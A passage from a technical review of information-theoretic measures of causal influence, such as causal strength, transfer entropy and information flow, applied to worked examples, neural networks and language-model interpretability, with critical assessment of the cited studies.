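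This requirement is hardest to meet when the inputs are almost perfectly correlated. If the copy never fails, X and Z never differ in the record, and the value of 1 bit depends entirely on knowing what the alarm would do if they differed. Estimation also becomes unreliable for continuous variables with nearly deterministic links. In a simulation, two such series copied each other with less and less noise. The true strength grew without limit, and the estimates developed large errors. The transfer entropy stayed at half a bit because adding the source's past always halved the variance of the prediction error.

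### Strengths of several arrows do not add up

Cutting either of the two arrows into the alarm gives a causal strength of 1 bit, and cutting both also gives 1 bit, because the alarm is equally random in all three cases. Causal strength therefore double-counts in the same way as the measures in the previous section.

Arrows can also have a strength of 0 individually but not jointly. Suppose a sender transmits a coin flip over three wires and a receiver takes the majority of the three copies. Cutting one wire doesn't change the result, because the other two copies still form a majority, so each wire's arrow has a strength of 0. The joint strength of the three arrows isn't 0, because the message is lost if all three wires are cut. An analyst who tests arrows one at a time would wrongly conclude that the receiver doesn't need any of them.

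Cutting several arrows requires feeding each open end an independent input. An earlier measure by Ay and Krakauer instead keeps the original dependence between the open ends. In a device with perfect copying, the two replacement bits would then always match and the alarm would stay off. The two arrows together would have a strength of 0 although each alone has 1 bit, which violates heredity.

### Which value is right depends on the purpose

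Janzing and colleagues accept that the best way to measure an influence may vary with what the result is for, and they don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates. The alarm example supports this view. An engineer who wants to know whether the device needs the wire from X should use causal strength, which is 1 bit. An observer who already reads Z gains 0.47 bits by also reading X. A saboteur who can set X but can't see Z has no control over the alarm, which agrees with the total flow of 0. Locality is a sensible requirement for the engineer's measure but not for the observer's, which should depend on how closely X follows Z.

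Researchers still use causal strength to rank the arrows of a network. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) applies it to concepts inferred from social surveys, overall and for each country. The arrow into demographic attributes had negligible strength, as expected, since economic hardship doesn't change a person's age. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (Shao and Logothetis, 2022) reports limitations of both transfer entropy and a time-series version of causal strength for short, recurring events in brain recordings, and proposes a modified version.

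### The effect of one value of a cause

Causal strength and information flow are averages over all the values of a source. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) objects that causal strength therefore doesn't show how influence differs from one occasion to another. Schamberg and colleagues make the same objection to both measures with their lottery example. They distinguish the lottery's effect across a population, which is small because almost nobody wins, from the large effect of winning. Statisticians usually measure the effect of winning as the difference in average spending between winners and everyone else, which is in dollars and doesn't depend on the odds of winning.

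They also object that neither measure fully separates a source's direct effect on a target from its effect through an intermediate variable (a mediator). Imposing the mediator's value blocks the indirect path, but it also prevents the mediator from varying as it normally would. The joint strength of all the arrows might be used as the total effect, but this fails when the paths cancel, as they might for the contraceptive pill, which both raises and lowers the risk of thrombosis. The total effect is then zero, but the heredity condition requires the joint strength to be positive if any single arrow has positive strength.

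Schamberg and colleagues define four effects of setting X to a particular value x. Each is a relative entropy between the target's distribution after the intervention and its distribution in a comparison case where some or all of the influence of X comes from a randomly drawn value x′:

Total effect: D( p(Y|do(x)) ‖ Σ_x′ p(x′) p(Y|do(x′)) )

Controlled direct effect, with the mediator held at z: D( p(Y|do(x),do(z)) ‖ Σ_x′ p(x′) p(Y|do(x′),do(z)) )

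Natural direct effect: D( p(Y|do(x)) ‖ Σ_x′,z′ p(x′) p(z′|do(x)) p(Y|do(x′),z′) )

Natural indirect effect: D( p(Y|do(x)) ‖ Σ_x′,z′ p(x′) p(z′|do(x′)) p(Y|do(x),z′) )

In the natural direct effect, the mediator responds to x but the target receives x′ directly. The natural indirect effect swaps x and x′.

In the version of the alarm where X is the original and Z is the copy, X affects the alarm both directly and through Z. The effects are the same for X = 0 and X = 1.

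| Effect of setting X | Alarm on after setting X | Alarm on in the comparison case | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Natural direct | 10% | 50%, because the alarm receives a random bit instead of X | 0.53 bits |
| Natural indirect | 10% | 50%, because Z copies a random bit instead of X | 0.53 bits |
| Controlled direct | 0% or 100%, depending on Z | 50% | 1 bit |

The direct and indirect effects are both large, but they cancel because changing X usually changes Z too. Schamberg and colleagues note that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, because every effect is a non-negative size with no direction.

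They also prove how the controlled direct effect relates to the older measures if X influences Z and there are no other variables. Averaging it as if X and Z were independent gives the flow imposing Z, while averaging it over the combinations that actually occur gives causal strength. Both are 1 bit for the alarm, but they can differ. In the diamond network where Z copies X if X and Y match and is otherwise a coin flip, the flow from X imposing Y was 0.31 bits. The causal strength is 0.42 bits, because it counts only the cases where X and Y match, and X has more effect in those cases.

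Averaging can also make a rare cause look unimportant. In one of their examples, a reading Y shows a coin flip X correctly unless a fault Z occurs, which happens 10% of the time and makes Y random. The causal strength is 0.48 bits for the coin flip and only 0.06 bits for the fault. During a fault, however, the fault's specific effect is about 0.5 bits and the coin flip's is 0.

Schamberg and colleagues applied their measures to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and winter temperatures in the Pacific Northwest. They used 9,840 two-week averages from nine runs of a climate model. The effect of an El Niño year on temperature was roughly three times the average effect over El Niño, neutral and La Niña years. The temperature of the previous two weeks had an even larger effect. This effect was largest for a cold spell in an El Niño year, when it was about five times the effect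 of El Niño itself. The researchers warn that the effect of the previous temperature may not be causal, because pressure waves in the atmosphere could affect the temperature in both periods.

Estimating an effect for each value requires enough observations of that value, which is a problem for rare causes like winning the lottery. The results are also hard to interpret because they are in bits. Schamberg and colleagues acknowledge that bits are less intuitive than how many degrees warmer an El Niño year would be, and that the reduction in cancer risk from quitting smoking may be more useful.

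*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar measure for agents that learn by trial and error. It fixes the situation s, rather than a value of the cause, and calculates I(S′;A|S=s), the information that the agent's action A shares with the next state S′ of part of its surroundings. If the agent's actions don't depend on the situation, the average of this information over situations is the causal strength of the arrow from action to next state.

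### What a variable adds and what it passes on

Like information flow, causal strength and the effects defined by Schamberg and colleagues include information that a source only passes on. Suppose train A runs late and delays train B, which delays train C. If B had arrived on time, C might have too, so B has a large influence on C, even though B may have added no delay of its own. Janzing and colleagues (2021) use the term "intrinsic causal contribution" for the part that a variable adds itself.

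To calculate it, the analyst writes each variable as a function of its parents and a noise term N, which stands for everything that the parents don't determine. Substituting these equations into one another expresses the target entirely in terms of independent noise terms. The contribution of variable j is then the reduction in uncertainty about the target from learning that variable's noise term, when the noise terms in some set T are already known:

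I(N_j ; Y | N_T) = H(Y | N_T) − H(Y | N_j, N_T)

The value can depend on T, so Janzing and colleagues average over all orders of learning the noise terms, as in a Shapley value. The contributions then add up exactly to the target's entropy, which avoids the double counting of causal strength.

In the version of the alarm where X copies Z, X = Z XOR N, where N is 1 when a copying error occurs and 0 otherwise. The alarm is X XOR Z, which equals N, so it is on exactly when there is an error. X therefore contributes all 0.47 bits of the alarm's entropy, and Z contributes nothing. If Z is the copy, the contributions are swapped, because the variable that introduces the errors always contributes all the entropy. With perfect copying, both contributions are 0 because the alarm is constant.

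Janzing and colleagues show how noise terms can be treated as causes, even though no one can usually observe or set them, by describing an equivalent intervention on the variable itself. An experimenter waits until the variable's parents have taken their values, draws a new noise term at random, and sets the variable to the value that its usual equation gives. The system behaves statistically as before, but the experimenter now knows the noise term and can measure how the target depends on it.

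A drawback is that different equations can describe the same system. Suppose the copying errors arise because the device replaces the copy with a fresh coin flip 20% of the time, and the flip is wrong half the time. The error rate is still 10%, and no experiment on X, Y and Z could distinguish this device from the first. But the noise in X now includes the coin flip, and whether the flip causes an alarm depends on Z. The contributions become 0.37 bits for X and 0.10 bits for Z.

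Janzing and colleagues defend this dependence with an encryption example. Combining a text with a random key by XOR produces a cipher that is statistically independent of the text. The text contributed to the cipher, as anyone with the key can confirm, but a cipher generated at random without any text would have the same distribution. This defence works if someone could in principle find the key. If nothing could reveal which equations are correct, the division into contributions is partly a modelling choice.

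The contributions also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Someone with no record of train A would attribute its delay to B.

A simpler approach is to impose the source's own parents when calculating information flow, which leaves only the variation the source adds. For X in the alarm, this also gives 0.47 bits. Janzing and colleagues reject this approach because the result can jump when an arrow disappears. As the copying error approaches 50%, X becomes independent of Z, and the flow with Z imposed approaches 1 bit. Without the arrow from Z to X, X has no parents to impose, and the flow drops to 0.

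### Attributing a model's prediction to arrows

In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (June 2026) intervene on the arrows of a causal network to explain why a trained model's prediction for one input differs from a baseline. The analyst provides this network of the features, with the model's output as the final node. The method, DAG-SHAP, gives each feature a score in the units of the prediction, not in bits.

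The method fixes the arrows one at a time. A fixed arrow transmits the parent's value from the input being explained, while the parent's other arrows remain as they were. An arrow's score is the resulting change in the expected prediction, averaged over all orders in which the arrows into a feature are fixed before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows. Measuring causal strength also involves intervening on an arrow, but that arrow transmits random values and the result is averaged over all inputs.

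Sun and colleagues illustrate this with an output that is the larger of two features. X₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and X₂ is X₁ plus an independent amount with the same distribution. For X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, the output is 2. Shapley values based on setting whole features give X₁ a score of 0.75 and X₂ 1.25, which credits X₂ with some of what came from X₁. DAG-SHAP gives 1.5 to X₁ and 0.5 to X₂.

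The example uses a baseline of 0, but the method normally uses the average prediction, which is 1 here. With the average as the baseline, DAG-SHAP gives each feature 0.5, which seems right because X₁ and the amount that X₂ adds are each 0.5 above their averages. DAG-SHAP still corrects for inherited influence, since the method based on whole features would give 0.25 and 0.75. However, the claim that X₁ deserves the higher score depends on the baseline.

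Sun and colleagues then compared five methods on neural networks trained with simulated data, census data on income and a data set on young men's wages. The table shows the average error of DAG-SHAP and its closest competitor, measured against benchmark scores.

| Data | DAG-SHAP | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 6.84 | 19.80 |
| Census income | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Wages | 0.08 | 0.27 |

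The benchmark favours DAG-SHAP. Sun and colleagues constructed it by splitting features into copies with one outgoing arrow each, scoring the copies separately and adding up the scores, so it already assumes that arrows are the right units to score. The experiment therefore confirms that DAG-SHAP calculates what it is meant to, but not that its explanations are better for other purposes.

DAG-SHAP doesn't need the noise terms that intrinsic causal contributions depend on, so it avoids the choice between equivalent equations. However, it requires the causal network of the features. For the bank's loan model, we would have to know whether income influences where people live, and we can't learn that from the model.

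## Measuring information flow in a trained network

The calculations in the bank's loan model form a causal network that an analyst can know completely, even though the analyst can't use the model to find out how income affects where people live. In a neural network, each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by learned weights, adds the results and applies a fixed activation function. The causal graph has arrows from each unit to the units that use its output, and the weights and activation functions determine how each unit's output depends on its inputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) similarly treats language models as causal graphs whose nodes are the models' components.

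The analyst can also set any input or unit to any value and run the network again. This supplies any combinations missing from the record, which were an obstacle in the example of short circuits and fires. Unrecorded common causes can't interfere either, because the analyst can inspect everything that influences a unit. Running the network gives the probabilities p(b|do(a),do(s)) directly. The analyst still has to decide how the source should vary, whether the altered inputs should be realistic, and how to get a finite number of bits from continuous units.

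### How the source should vary

Under Ay and Polani's definition, an input varies as it does in natural data. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) uses uniform noise instead. Another option is the input distribution that maximizes the flow, and this maximum is the channel capacity.

Suppose a unit receives a brightness level from 1 to 8 and outputs 1 if the level is 8, and 0 otherwise. The level determines the output, so the flow equals the entropy of the output.

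| How brightness varies | Share of level 8 | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| As in natural data | 1% | 0.08 bits |
| Uniform noise | 12.5% | 0.54 bits |
| Capacity-achieving distribution | 50% | 1 bit |

Natural data are useful for measuring what affects a network in ordinary use, but the measured flow from a rare input is small even if its effect is large, as in the lottery example. Mattsson and colleagues object that these values change with the data set, whereas a network's ability to handle new inputs depends on its causal structure.

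Using noise still requires choosing a distribution. Uniform noise has the highest entropy among distributions over a fixed range, while Gaussian noise has the highest among those with a fixed variance. The choice also depends on the scale, since noise that is uniform in brightness is not uniform in the logarithm of brightness. Capacity doesn't depend on the scale, but the input distribution that achieves it here gives half the weight to a level that makes up 1% of the data.

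### Whether altered inputs should be realistic

Setting every pixel of an image to random noise produces static, and a network's response to static may reveal little about how it classifies photographs. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan applicant who is told that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. They argue that an explanation should involve only combinations of input values that occur naturally.

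This requirement can prevent us from telling which input the model uses. In the city where income and postcode always match, switching between the two realistic kinds of applicant gives a flow of 1 bit, but changes both inputs at once. We could only find out which one the model uses by testing an unrealistic applicant, such as a high earner from the south.

Hidden units raise the same problem. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for studying models that score other models' answers, cites a 2025 finding that some large effects of internal interventions are spurious, because the inserted values activate parts of the network that normal inputs never reach. The software fits a Gaussian to each component's normal activations and flags an inserted activation if its distance from the mean, scaled by the spread of the normal activations, is more than 2. Unless the software rescales this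 distance, the threshold seems far too strict, because a typical draw from a 768-dimensional Gaussian has a distance of about 28.

### Getting finite values from continuous units

If we randomize a network's input X, the flow from X to a hidden layer T equals their mutual information, because nothing else influences both. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why this value is useless in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions. For continuous inputs it is infinite, because arbitrarily small differences in the activations carry information about the input. For a finite set of inputs it is constant, because for almost any weights each input produces different activations. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, for example, it is 12 bits throughout training.

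One remedy is to sort the activations into bins, but the measured flow depends on the bin width. Suppose a unit's input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the unit multiplies it by 0.001. With bins 0.01 wide, all the outputs fall into one bin and the flow appears to be 0. With bins 0.0001 wide, they fill ten bins and the flow appears to be 3.3 bits.

This affected a debate about whether networks "compress" their inputs during training. In 2017 experiments, the binned mutual information between input and hidden layer fell during training. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the true value could not have changed. The binned value fell because training moved inputs of the same class closer together, until they shared bins. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) adds that bins wider than the gaps between classes make almost all the information appear lost.

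Goldfeld and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, in training and in use, so that the limited precision is a real property of the network. A unit with four equally likely inputs, three of which belong to one class, transmits 2 bits if the noise is much smaller than the gaps between the four outputs. If training pushes the outputs for those three inputs so close together that the noise hides their differences, the unit transmits 0.81 bits.

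A little noise barely harms performance. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks made an average of 50 errors without noise and 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. The estimates take a lot of computation, however. In one experiment the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, although the estimates stopped changing at 4 million. The result also depends on the amount of noise, so values from networks with different noise levels are not comparable.

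*Information Bottleneck* (2021) points out that exact calculation is possible in low-precision networks, whose units have only a few possible values. For other networks, *InfoQ* (2025) uses sliced mutual information, which averages over random one-dimensional projections and so avoids estimating probabilities in a high-dimensional space. None of these methods gives a single correct value for an ordinary continuous layer. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a comparison of earlier studies found that the choice of estimator strongly affected their results.

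The problem doesn't arise if the target is a classifier's answer. With three classes, the flow to the answer can't exceed log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, even from a continuous source.

### Explaining an image classifier

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues applied Ay and Polani's measure to image classifiers. Their method trains a generator, a network that turns a few numbers, called latent factors, into an image. The causal factors α should influence the classifier's answer Y, and the remaining factors β should account for the other variation among the images. For instance, if a classifier sorts coloured shapes by colour, α should control colour and β should control shape.

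In the causal network, α and β are independent causes of the image, and the image causes the answer. Removing the arrow from α to the image would leave α and Y unconnected, so the association between them comes only from the influence of α. A rule of Pearl's calculus then allows one to replace intervention with observation:

p(y | do(α)) = p(y | α)

Substituting this into the formula for information flow gives the mutual information I(α;Y). The two quantities would not generally be equal if α and β had a common cause or if β influenced α.

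The generator's training maximizes

I(α;Y) + λ D

where D measures how well the generated images match the distribution of the real ones, and λ sets how much this matters. Without D, the generator could increase the flow by producing unrealistic images.

Each training step on MNIST estimates the flow by drawing 100 values of α and combining each with 25 random values of β. Averaging the classifier's probabilities over the 25 images for each α estimates p(y|do(α)), and averaging over all 2,500 images gives the denominator of the log ratio. This method measures the total flow, so a factor whose effect depends entirely on β, like one switch of the staircase light, would score 0. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also describe a version that imposes β and would detect such a factor.

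They choose the number of factors and λ as follows:

1. Train the generator only to match the data, without causal factors, and add other factors until the match stops improving.
2. Convert one of these into a causal factor, and raise λ until the match is about as good as before.
3. Repeat step 2 until the flow stops rising, and use the settings from just before it levelled off.

For a linear generator and a classifier with a straight boundary, they prove that if the data vary equally in every direction, the best causal factor moves a data point at right angles to the boundary and the other factors move it parallel to the boundary. If the classifier instead requires a point to be on the correct side of two boundaries, the explanation depends on λ, because the flow term pushes both causal factors towards the same diagonal while the data term pushes them apart.

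The experiments covered three classifiers.

| Images | Classifier's accuracy | Causal factors | Other factors | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 (MNIST) | 99.6% | 1 | 7 | 0.05 |
| Digits 1, 4 and 9 (MNIST) | 99.6% | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| T-shirts, dresses and coats (Fashion MNIST) | 95.2% | 2 | 4 | 0.05 |

For the digits 3 and 8, changing the causal factor opened or closed the loops that distinguish them and changed the classifier's answer. Changing the other factors altered features such as thickness and slant but not the answer.

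For the clothes, the flow from the causal factors reached 1.03 nats, or 1.49 of the possible 1.58 bits. Someone who knows these factors therefore has at most 0.10 bits of uncertainty about the classifier's answer. The error rate of the best guess can't exceed half the remaining bits, or 5%, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that the factors explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour. But the 95% figure applies to generated images, and the training was designed to increase the flow.

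In a more independent test, the researchers converted real images into factors, replaced one factor in each with a random value and generated new images. Replacing a causal factor lowered the classifier's accuracy significantly, while replacing any other factor had a negligible effect. The information flow from each factor was likewise high for the causal factors and low for the rest.

The causal claim is sound for the generator and classifier together, because someone can set α, generate an image and see the classifier's answer change. But α may not match a single feature that the classifier uses. If coats in the data were always dark, one factor in a realistic generator might change both shape and darkness, and the flow would not show which of them affected the answer. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that the causal interpretation depends on their modelling decisions. *Unsupervised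 Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021) later used the same measure to explain classifiers in terms of binary concepts.

### Effective information and pruning

Mattsson and colleagues measured the flow between successive layers instead. They set every unit in a layer L₁ independently to random values and calculated the mutual information with the next layer, L₂:

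EI = I(L₁; L₂), with L₁ set to uniform noise

Effective information is Ay and Polani's information flow from one layer to the next, except that uniform noise replaces the first layer's usual distribution.

For a single connection, effective information rises with the weight and then falls. A small weight confines the outputs to a few bins, and a very large one pushes most of them to the activation function's upper limit. The peak is at a weight of about 2.72 for sigmoid, 1.31 for tanh and 1 for ReLU. The largest weights in a network are therefore not always the most influential. This result depends on binning, since without bins a connection with any positive weight would transmit infinitely many bits.

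When several connections lead to the same unit, their effects can overlap. Mattsson and colleagues define a layer's sensitivity as the sum of the effective information of its individual connections, each measured in isolation. Degeneracy is the sensitivity minus the layer's actual effective information. For example, if two units feed a third with equal weights, a medium output could mean that either one was high, so the layer transmits less information than the sum of what its connections would transmit separately.

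Mattsson and colleagues tracked these quantities while training two kinds of small network, three times each. One classified iris flowers from four measurements. The other classified the digits 0 to 4 from images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels, and its layers had 25, 6, 6 and 5 units. Effective information changed most when the networks' errors were falling fastest, and was mostly flat once they started to overfit. This is weak evidence that effective information explains generalization, because both effective information and error depend on the weights and would change quickly whenever the weights do. The layers of the digit network developed more distinct combinations of sensitivity and degeneracy. Mattsson and colleagues attribute this to the harder task, but the digit network was also larger.

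The calculation is feasible only for narrow layers. Mattsson and colleagues used 10 million noise samples, which was enough for layers of up to six units with eight bins per unit. With the same bins, the 25 inputs of the digit network have about 4 × 10²² combinations, so sampling bias would make the estimate far too high.

In *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning*, Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to decide which units to remove from a network when the training data are unavailable. They fed 5,000 samples of Gaussian noise into the network and estimated the mutual information across each connection. They then summed the values for each unit and removed the units with the lowest totals.

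Ferianc and colleagues tested 12 small networks on each of two image collections, CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) and SVHN (house numbers). The error rate rose slightly less with this method than with five others, including random removal, mainly when they removed few units. They call the improvements marginal. The method did poorly on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, whose mostly black images look nothing like Gaussian noise, and it got worse as networks got deeper.

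When only the network's input is randomized, the scores don't measure information flow between hidden units. The same noise reaches many units, so two connected units can share information through this common cause even if the connection between them is weak. Measuring the flow from a hidden unit requires setting that unit's value directly.

### Following a particular message

Effective information measures how much a layer transmits but not what the information is about. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) define a measure called M-information flow to follow a particular message M through a system such as the brain, using recordings alone. A connection carries information about M if what it transmits has positive mutual information with M, either by itself or given what some of the other connections transmit at the same time.

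The second possibility matters when a system encrypts a message M, so that one connection carries M XOR Z and another the random key Z. Under the definition by Venkatesh and colleagues, both connections carry information about M, because each is informative once the other is known. If the definition considered each connection alone, the message would seem to vanish and then reappear where a unit combines the two. Their definition guarantees that if no connection carries information about M at one step, none does later.

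Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, then tested whether this measure can predict the results of interventions. They used artificial networks as stand-ins for brains, where experiments are much harder. For a unit V, they calculate

F(V) = max over sets S of other units in the layer of I(M; V | S)

and multiply this by the absolute weight of a connection to get the flow along that connection. In the encryption example, the one-bit message counts fully for both units, so these values can't be added up. The search over sets also restricts the method to narrow layers. Each unit in a layer of 6 has 32 possible sets, and every additional unit doubles the number.

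The mutual information is estimated by training a separate classifier to guess a binary message from the activations. If both values of the message are equally common and the classifier is right 90% of the time, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the message. Conditional mutual information is estimated as the difference between two such lower bounds, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

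Venkatesh and colleagues use two counterexamples to show that no such measure can predict the effects of interventions in every case. In the first, a unit carries a lot of information about the message, but its outgoing weights are 0, so removing it changes nothing. In the second, a unit carries no information about the message but acts as a gate that lets the message through.

In their experiments, the networks learned to make yes-or-no predictions from data that included a protected attribute. For census data, they predicted whether a person had a high income, and the attribute was sex. The researchers measured the flow of information about the true answer (accuracy flow) and about the attribute (bias flow), then deleted one connection at a time. The table gives the correlation between each connection's flow and the resulting change in accuracy or bias, from the first layer of connections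 to the last. A negative value means that deleting connections with more flow tended to reduce accuracy or bias more.

| Data | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census, small network | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census, larger network | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| MNIST | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, 0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, 0.03, 0.12 |

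The flow predicted the effects fairly well in the early layers of the census networks, but hardly at all in the last layers or for MNIST. Part of the correlation may come from the weights, because the flow along a connection includes its weight, and deleting a large weight tends to have a large effect anyway.

Venkatesh and colleagues also reduced bias by gradually shrinking the weights with the most bias flow relative to accuracy flow. On the simulated data, this lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by 2, on average over 100 networks. Choosing weights by the opposite ratio increased bias. On the census data, choosing at random gave results between the two. The measure is therefore useful for selecting connections to test in small networks, although researchers can also delete each connection in an artificial network and observe the effect.

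### Activation patching in current language models

Researchers who study current language models usually intervene without calculating bits. Their main method is activation patching, which *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes in three steps:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt that produces the behaviour of interest, and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that produces a different answer.
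3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace some of the activations with the stored ones.

The result is often a ratio:

faithfulness = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of France and the corrupted one asks for the capital of Italy. The logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. If patching one component raises the difference on the corrupted prompt to 2, the faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75%.

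One can also insert corrupted activations into the clean run, and the two directions may give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, restoring one restores the answer, but corrupting only one leaves it unchanged. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of models that process both audio and text, patches everything outside a selected group of components to test whether the group is sufficient.

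Unlike information flow, faithfulness has a sign, so it shows whether a component supports the answer or works against it. But it describes particular pairs of prompts and one chosen score, whereas flow covers every possible answer and a distribution of source values. Patching could supply the probabilities for a flow calculation. Suppose we insert an activation into a fixed third prompt, taking it from the France prompt half the time and from the Italy prompt the other half. If the France activation makes the model answer "Paris" 90% of the time and "Rome" otherwise, and the Italy activation does the reverse, the flow from the activation to the answer is 0.53 bits.

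Recent work has made patching more careful. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) patched three language models, including Qwen3-4B, on 512 test questions, after using 128 other questions to choose where to intervene. The researchers corrected each effect for that of a random disturbance of the same size, since any disturbance might change the model's decision. They reported the effects as changes in how strongly the model preferred one option, not in bits.

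A full search of a larger model takes a lot of compute because every component needs a separate run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes a faster approximation called attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch. Researchers then check the most promising components with exact patching.

No one appears to have published a calculation of Ay and Polani's measure for a current large language model. The phrase "information flow" is common in research on these models, but it usually means something else. In *METER* (2026), a study of causal reasoning, it refers to saliency scores, which estimate the importance of the connection from one word to another. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses the phrase for the results of patching, and notes that these show where information flows but not what the information is.

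Activations in large models have thousands of dimensions, so choosing a realistic distribution for them is difficult, and estimating the flow would take many runs. Two prompts are often enough to find out whether a component matters for one behaviour. Information flow would be more useful for averaging over many prompts or comparing effects on different kinds of answer. An analyst could keep the calculation manageable by taking the source values from a fixed list of prompts and using only the model's next word as the target.

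## Applying transfer entropy to training runs, text and reasoning

Transfer entropy requires series recorded over time, but a network that classifies images has no obvious time steps. It processes each image in a single pass, and its response doesn't depend on the previous image. An analyst must therefore decide what counts as a time step, and the meaning of the transfer entropy depends on that choice.

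| What the analyst records | Next time step | What transfer entropy can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| The output of a unit for each image | The next image | The order of the images, or learning between them |
| The state of part of a model after each pass through the training data | The next pass | One part learning before another |
| Text | The next token or message | Earlier text that helps to predict later text |

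Suppose one unit detects dogs and another detects bicycles, with no connection between them. Half of the photos, chosen at random, show a dog. If someone arranges the photos so that a bicycle appears exactly when the previous photo showed a dog, the transfer entropy from the dog unit to the bicycle unit is 1 bit. Now suppose the photos come in random order and the second unit copies the first. The first unit determines the second, but the transfer entropy is 0, because both respond to the same photo and neither response helps predict the response to the next photo.

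### Feedback connections between units

An early attempt to use transfer entropy inside a network came from Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter (2017), in *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks*. They wanted to improve AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers, by adding connections that run backwards, as many do in the brain. Their method had four steps:

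1. Train the network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way.
2. Run it on all the images, and record a 1 for each unit whose activation exceeds 0.001 and a 0 otherwise.
3. Treat the images of each class as successive time steps. Calculate the transfer entropy from each unit to units in later layers, with history lengths of 1, and average over the ten classes.
4. Wherever the average is below a threshold, add a weak connection from the later unit back to the earlier one, with a larger weight if the layers are further apart.

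Accuracy rose from 85.50% to 94.62%, close to the best result Herzog and colleagues list from other methods (96.53%). Giving all feedback connections the same weight raised it to only 87.1%, and strengthening the forward connections instead raised it to 88.0%. When they shuffled the feedback weights, accuracy fell to 18.3%.

Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021), in *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, used the measure during training instead. They recorded whether the output of each unit exceeded a threshold for successive training examples, and calculated transfer entropy between units in neighbouring layers. The value T then changed how far training moved the weight w between the two units:

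Δw = −η (1 − T) ∂C/∂w

C is the error that training is meant to reduce, and η is the learning rate. If T is 0.2, the weight moves 80% as far as usual.

They first tested this on XOR with a network of five units. Over ten runs, the network needed an average of 62 passes through the training data (epochs) with the feedback and 250 without it, counting each failed run as 300 epochs. But they used a learning rate that suited the feedback version, and the ordinary network learned faster at a higher rate. On ten small data sets, the feedback version needed fewer epochs on all ten and had higher average accuracy on six. The epoch counts leave out the preliminary training used to compute the transfer entropies.

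In *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024) restricted the calculation for larger networks to the last two layers. They compared how long each version took to reach a target accuracy.

| Data | Epochs with feedback | Epochs without | Total time with feedback | Total time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 6 | 10,550 s | 492 s |
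| Fashion MNIST | 23 | 28 | 1,720 s | 1,162 s |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 5 | 7 | 128 s | 53 s |
| SVHN | 9 | 11 | 4,587 s | 5,369 s |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 3 | 3 | 1,138 s | 102 s |

The feedback saved up to five epochs but made training slower overall on four of the five data sets. Including all pairs of convolutional kernels would have added about three days per epoch on USPS, a very simple data set. The accuracies are also surprisingly high. The ordinary network reached 98% on CIFAR-10 in six epochs, more than any result Herzog and colleagues list, so this may not be accuracy on unseen images.

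### Why the gains don't show what drives the output

In a trained feedforward network that sees independent images in random order, the true transfer entropy between any two units is 0, but Herzog and colleagues report an average of 0.8 before adding feedback. That value must come from the order of the images, the estimation or a calculation that differs from the published formula, so it can't measure how strongly one unit drives another within an image.

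Their rule also adds feedback where transfer entropy is low. They argue that a low value between distant units indicates a long path worth amplifying. The weighting by layer distance may therefore explain part of the gain, and none of their controls kept this weighting while choosing the pairs at random. They also calculated transfer entropy from the labelled images of the whole data set, so the labels of the test images may have influenced the choice of connections.

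During training, one example can affect the response to the next by changing the weights, so transfer entropy can be nonzero. But the 2021 formula uses the unit in the later layer as the source and the unit in the earlier layer as the target, which reverses the direction of the network's computation. Moldovan and colleagues also report negative values and values as high as 6, which are impossible for a target with two states. With T = 6, the formula moves a weight in the wrong direction, and five times as far as usual.

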